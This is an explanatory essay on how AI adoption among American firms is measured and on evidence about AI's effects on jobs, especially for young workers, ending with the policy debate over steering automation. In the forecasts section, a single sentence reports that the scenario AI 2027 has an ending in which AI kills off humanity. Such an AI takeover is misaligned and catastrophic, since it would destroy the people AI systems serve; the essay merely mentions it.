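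Goldschlag attributed the low BTOS rate to the survey's having asked only about AI use in production. Bick, Blandin, Deming and two colleagues agree in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A comparable European survey asks about use in production and use for any purpose, and about five times as many firms report the second as the first. If the same ratio held in the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, 34% would have used it for some purpose.

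The new question produced half that figure. Starting from the 10% of October 2025, the same method predicts 45%, which is even further off. Wording therefore accounts for the jump in November but not for most of the gap with Europe. The St. Louis Fed post suggests that the gap is partly due to the European form, which lists eight technologies for firms to go through, while the BTOS has one general question.

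Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in the unit counted are probably the main reason for the gap between the BTOS rate and the executives' 78%. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the BTOS rate for the same winter by employment, it rose to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

Another possibility is that the wrong people fill in the form. Yotzov and colleagues object that BTOS respondents are typically not executives and may not know what their firm does with AI. At the end of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents said they didn't know. Even if all those firms had used AI, the rate would have been about 29% instead of 18%. That upper limit doesn't account for respondents who wrongly answered no.

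Much of the rest probably comes from what people think is worth reporting. If about 41% of workers use generative AI, almost every firm with 250 employees must have someone who does, unless the users are concentrated in a few companies. They do not seem to be concentrated in large ones, since a survey of individuals in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found virtually identical use in small and large businesses. Yet only about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes to the BTOS in October 2026. At the other firms, the person filling in the form either does not know that employees use AI or does not think their use counts as the business using it.

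The executive surveys probably count much lighter use. Their questions cover particular applications, such as writing text with a language model, and the executives who replied personally used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel some pressure to report that their company uses AI.

Some higher figures come from samples that do not represent American business as a whole. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that this figure covers firms in the transaction data of one company, Ramp, and counts any payment for AI during the month. Benaich also describes a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but 36% of them worked for organisations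 with revenue above $1 billion.

The BTOS remains the best guide to how many American businesses consider themselves users of AI, but it is a poor guide to how many have employees who use it. Goldschlag's description of adoption as "quite low" holds only for the first count. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in the Federal Reserve paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. New Census questions should help to separate how widely AI is used from how heavily. In March 2026 the Bureau asked workers about AI on the job (Route Fifty, *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count*, 2026), and Goldschlag notes that another of its business surveys is due to ask firms how much they spend on AI.

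## Whether AI is displacing workers, and what policy should do

The share of businesses that use AI doesn't measure what happens to their workers. People discussing AI and jobs often fail to distinguish between a task that AI has taken over, a job that an employer has cut, and an occupation that is exposed to AI, meaning that its tasks overlap with what AI can do. If a bookkeeper's software starts to sort receipts, the bookkeeper has lost a task but may well keep the job. Every other bookkeeper in the country also counts as exposed, even those who still work on paper.

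Automation threatens a job mainly when it covers most of the job's tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast telephone operators displaced by automatic switching with academic economists who get a tool for their expense reports. Demand for labour falls sharply for the operators but much less for the economists.

### What employers report

Goldschlag and eight co-authors studied tasks and jobs separately in *The impact of AI on the workforce* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), using answers to the AI supplement that the Census Bureau added to the BTOS in the winter of 2023–24. About 27% of firms using AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only about 5% said it had changed their headcount, split about evenly between increases and decreases. Firms expected the two rates to reach nearly 35% and 12% in the near future, with slightly more planning to add staff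 than to cut them. On The New Bazaar, Goldschlag added that more of the firms using AI said they needed more skilled workers than said they needed fewer.

These are early answers, and the question can miss some effects on employment. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of that as AI reducing employment. The survey counts firms rather than workers, so 25 large firms that cut staff would balance 25 small ones that hired. It also can't detect jobs lost at a firm without AI whose customers move to a rival that has it.

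Most later evidence is consistent with this. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a survey in which 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. It also cites a study in which firms that adopted business AI tools increased employment by 10% over two years, though such firms may have been expanding anyway. But personnel executives say AI mainly leads firms to merge roles and avoid hiring, effects that the Census question is likely to miss. Announced layoffs are also poor evidence. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that a chief executive would rather attribute job cuts to AI than admit to having over-hired after the pandemic.

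For his own example, Goldschlag compared programmers, who write and test code, with software developers, who also work out what a program is for and how it fits the rest of the business. He said on the podcast that the number of programmers had fallen by 8% or 9% in a year and the number of developers by less than a quarter of a percent. He gave the years as 2013 and 2014, but the headcounts he quoted were for 2023, so he almost certainly meant 2023 and 2024. There were about 120,000 programmers and 1.6 million developers, so the two occupations together shrank by less than 1%.

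He thought developers were safer because language models could do single tasks but struggled to string them together. In May 2025 he used the models to brainstorm and to write code, which still had bugs, and thought they couldn't match his "research taste". His view that models struggle to string tasks together quickly became outdated. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Online job postings for developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year before SIEPR's review, so developers as a whole still seem to be in demand, although young developers have done much worse.

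### Exposure scores and unemployment

To look for effects beyond individual firms, economists give each occupation an exposure score and compare workers with high and low scores. A widely used version by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock is:

exposure = (A + 0.5 × B) ÷ number of tasks

A is the number of tasks that a person could do in half the time with a language model. B is the number that would also need other software or an image generator to be done that fast. An occupation with ten tasks, three counted in A and four in B, scores 0.5. Felten, Raj and Seamans instead surveyed about 2,000 gig workers on how AI applications relate to the abilities that jobs require. Webb compared the wording of AI patents with that of job descriptions.

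Exposure scores are only a rough guide to how many workers in an occupation use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a 2026 survey, found that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, compared with a predicted 61%. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it at roughly double the predicted rate. The Felten score also does not distinguish workers whom AI replaces from those it helps.

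Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, measured occupations' exposure to AI using five scores from four papers, with Felten's as the main one. They applied these scores to the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.94 points in the least exposed.

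They then looked for less obvious signs of displacement. The workers most exposed to AI were the least likely to leave the labour force, and they were no more likely than before to move to less exposed occupations. Employment kept growing in the industries with the most exposed workers. Growth had flattened in two parts of the information sector where more than a third of businesses used AI, but they could not tell whether AI was responsible, because those industries had also hired heavily after the pandemic.

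The result was broadly the same under all five scores. In *All Quiet on the AI Front*, their summary of the study, Eckhardt and Goldschlag report that three scores showed no statistically significant difference between the most exposed workers and other workers. The other two, which were based on language models' judgments of which tasks AI could do, showed unemployment rising 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points faster among the most exposed.

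The authors say that none of this identifies cause and effect. Exposed workers are better paid and better educated, and such workers usually suffer less when the labour market weakens, so without AI their unemployment might have risen by even less than 0.30 percentage points. The study also gives an example of how AI could eliminate jobs outside the exposed group. A firm has one skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes on a third of the skilled worker's tasks, and that worker uses the time to do a colleague's job. The firm keeps the exposed worker and dismisses the colleague.

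SIEPR reran the analysis with data into 2026. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 in the least exposed. SIEPR reads this as a general softening of the labor market rather than a loss of jobs to AI, but the gap between the two increases has nearly closed. If both calculations start from the same 2022 level, unemployment since early 2025 has risen by almost half a point among the most exposed and fallen slightly among the least exposed. This period is too short to establish an AI effect, but the change makes the original finding less reassuring than it was in 2025.

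### The dispute over young workers

Later in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published a more worrying result in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they have since updated (2026). They use payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They too find no widespread displacement. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring.

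Earlier versions reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but those figures adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It has widened by 4 points since then, rather than the 6 points implied by comparing the current figure with the original 13%.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If 8% of workers in exposed jobs are aged 22 to 25, a 19% shortfall among them removes only about 1.5% of all exposed jobs. Unemployment would rise by less than that, because some of the people not hired would find other work.

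Eckhardt and Goldschlag checked young workers separately and found unemployment rising slowly among the exposed and unexposed alike. But the CPS is imprecise for such a small group. Suppose that in one month it reaches 50,000 people in the labour force, of whom 10,000 are in the most exposed fifth and 800 of those are aged 22 to 25. An unemployment rate of 3% for the whole fifth would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, while a rate of 5% for the 800 would have a margin of about 1.5 points. Pooling several months helps, but only a large change among the young workers would stand out. Chandar told Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, that he had reached a conclusion much like the sceptics' when he used the CPS a few months earlier.

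The CPS also classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has only worked in a café and can't find a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, some of its effect will appear in the wrong exposure group.

Payroll records have their own biases. The Stanford sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and it overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys, that it shrinks after they control for education, and that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They present their findings as descriptive rather than as an estimate of AI's effect.

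The timing is the most serious difficulty. David Deming of Harvard said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. Interest rates were also rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists after they account for both factors. But Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that their February 2026 version linked the declines before 2024 to the wider economy. The 19% figure starts in November 2022, so it includes declines they had largely attributed to other causes. The widening since 2024 is better evidence of an AI effect.

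In Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks why AI would reduce demand for 22-year-old engineers while firms hired more 40-year-olds, and why pay did not fall in the affected jobs. A possible answer is that AI replaces textbook knowledge but makes experience more valuable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on documented knowledge and rose among experienced workers in those that depend on practice. This fits the explanation, though the researchers found the pattern after the puzzle had arisen. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found that employment in exposed occupations fell only among the young and that any effect on national unemployment was slight.

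In March 2026, Ozimek and Goldschlag responded to the popular claim that AI is shutting graduates out of work. In *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, they object to relying on the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 80 of 100 young people have jobs and 10 are looking, unemployment is 11%. If five of those ten stop looking, it drops to 6%, although no one has found a job. Young people without degrees had been giving up the search in this way, which made graduates look worse by comparison.

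The two economists therefore used the employment rate, the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who work. It had fallen for graduates and slightly more for non-graduates, and excluding students made little difference. Call-centre and data-entry workers, the less skilled workers whom AI might most easily replace, made up only about 3% of young workers. The economists concluded that the open question is why young people in general are struggling.

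This is a good answer to claims about graduates. EPI's *Class of 2026* also casts doubt on AI as the cause of their difficulties. Macro Mostly's *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly* finds that graduates have lost ground relative to others their age, but less than it appears, because they have had less time in the workforce. The Stanford study, however, compares occupations rather than degrees. Young people could be struggling for some other reason while AI reduces hiring in particular occupations, and the employment rate for a whole age group wouldn't separate the two effects.

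### Forecasts and public worry

On The New Bazaar, Goldschlag also recommended *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others about the arrival of superhuman AI. He said that growth of 10% or 30% a year seemed "kind of wacky" to economists, but that the scenario was worth engaging with because the future was so uncertain. He and his host treated its authors as optimists about growth, in contrast to "doomers" who worry about safety. This contrast is misleading because AI kills off humanity in one of the scenario's two endings.

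In the Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* (October 2025), Goldschlag published results from a survey of more than 1,500 American workers. Of those surveyed, 42% saw AI as a threat to jobs in general, but only 24% saw it as a threat to their own careers. People who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to fear for jobs in general. Goldschlag suggests that using AI makes its limits obvious, though people who dislike AI may also avoid it.

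In the article's statistical model, pessimistic beliefs, such as the belief that America no longer values hard work, account for about 47% of the explained variation in worry about jobs. Use of AI accounts for most of the rest, and income, age and other characteristics for about a sixth. These shares add up to 100% because they leave out the variation that the model doesn't explain, so they don't show that pessimism explains nearly half of all worry about AI.

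In May 2026, Eckhardt and Goldschlag wrote about students' reactions to AI for the Economic Innovation Group, starting from a Gallup poll in which 42% of bachelor's students had reconsidered their choice of degree because of it. Fewer have acted on it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites Gallup's finding that 16% of enrolled students had changed their major.

### Should governments steer AI?

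Some economists want governments to steer AI towards tools that help workers and away from tools that replace them. They often target what Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, both co-authors of Goldschlag's, call so-so automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity too little to create new demand for labour. A machine that greatly reduces a firm's costs lets the firm lower prices and expand, and its customers can spend the savings elsewhere. Supermarket self-checkout, a standard example of so-so automation, passes the cashier's work to the customer and saves too little to have much of that effect.

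Goldschlag argued against steering, both on the podcast and in a June 2025 essay, *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*. His first point is that technology is unpredictable. In 1964 the inventor of the laser still called it "a solution seeking a problem". To identify so-so automation in advance, officials would have to predict whether a tool will help workers or replace them, how far it will raise productivity, and whether other firms will create jobs as a result.

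Acemoglu replies that governments already influence the direction of technology, often unintentionally. With Andrea Manera and Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. A firm may therefore automate a job even when a worker would do it more cheaply before tax. Correcting this does not require a forecast about any particular invention. Goldschlag's objection applies more strongly to plans to fund research into tools that complement workers, which Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed in 2023, because someone would have to decide which tools qualify. Even then, a wrong guess would waste a grant but would not block a technology.

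Goldschlag also argues that blocking so-so automation may block later technologies that would have grown out of it. His example comes from James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who studied AT&T's replacement of telephone operators with mechanical switches. Many operators lost their jobs, and those who found new ones tended to earn less. But later cohorts of young women found other work without a lasting loss of wages, and the switches led to modern digital networks. The example shows that a so-so technology can lead to valuable ones, but not how often that happens. Governments can also steer technology without banning it. Acemoglu points to renewable energy, where public support made wind and solar power cheaper.

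Goldschlag also sees benefits in so-so automation. In services where productivity grows slowly, employers must still raise wages to compete for workers with more productive industries, so prices rise. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. He would accept technology that displaces workers in these services because it would hold prices down. But so-so automation by definition saves little money, so it can have little effect on prices. If a kiosk does a cashier's $20 of work for $19, it can lower the cost of checkout by only 5%. A $5 kiosk could lower prices substantially, but it would not be so-so automation.

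Even well-informed officials might write rules that protect the largest AI companies, which know more about the technology than their regulators do. Those who favour steering also worry about concentrated power. But Acemoglu and Johnson argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that a small group of technology leaders already chooses AI's direction, so leaving AI alone also favours the largest companies.

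Goldschlag would instead adopt policies that are "a good idea either way", such as better electricity transmission and help for displaced workers to move into other industries. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reply that compensating people afterwards is costly and often incomplete, so it can be worth changing the technology beforehand. Brynjolfsson has argued that machines built to imitate people weaken workers' bargaining power, which may make it harder for them to secure the help Goldschlag wants for them. In an essay in *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024), Brynjolfsson also rejects the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds by passing for a human, as a measure of intelligence.

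There is less disagreement about taxes. Taxing labour and machines more equally could meet Goldschlag's own test, because the case for it doesn't depend on how many jobs AI replaces. The main objection, a familiar one in tax policy, is that higher taxes on equipment would discourage investment.
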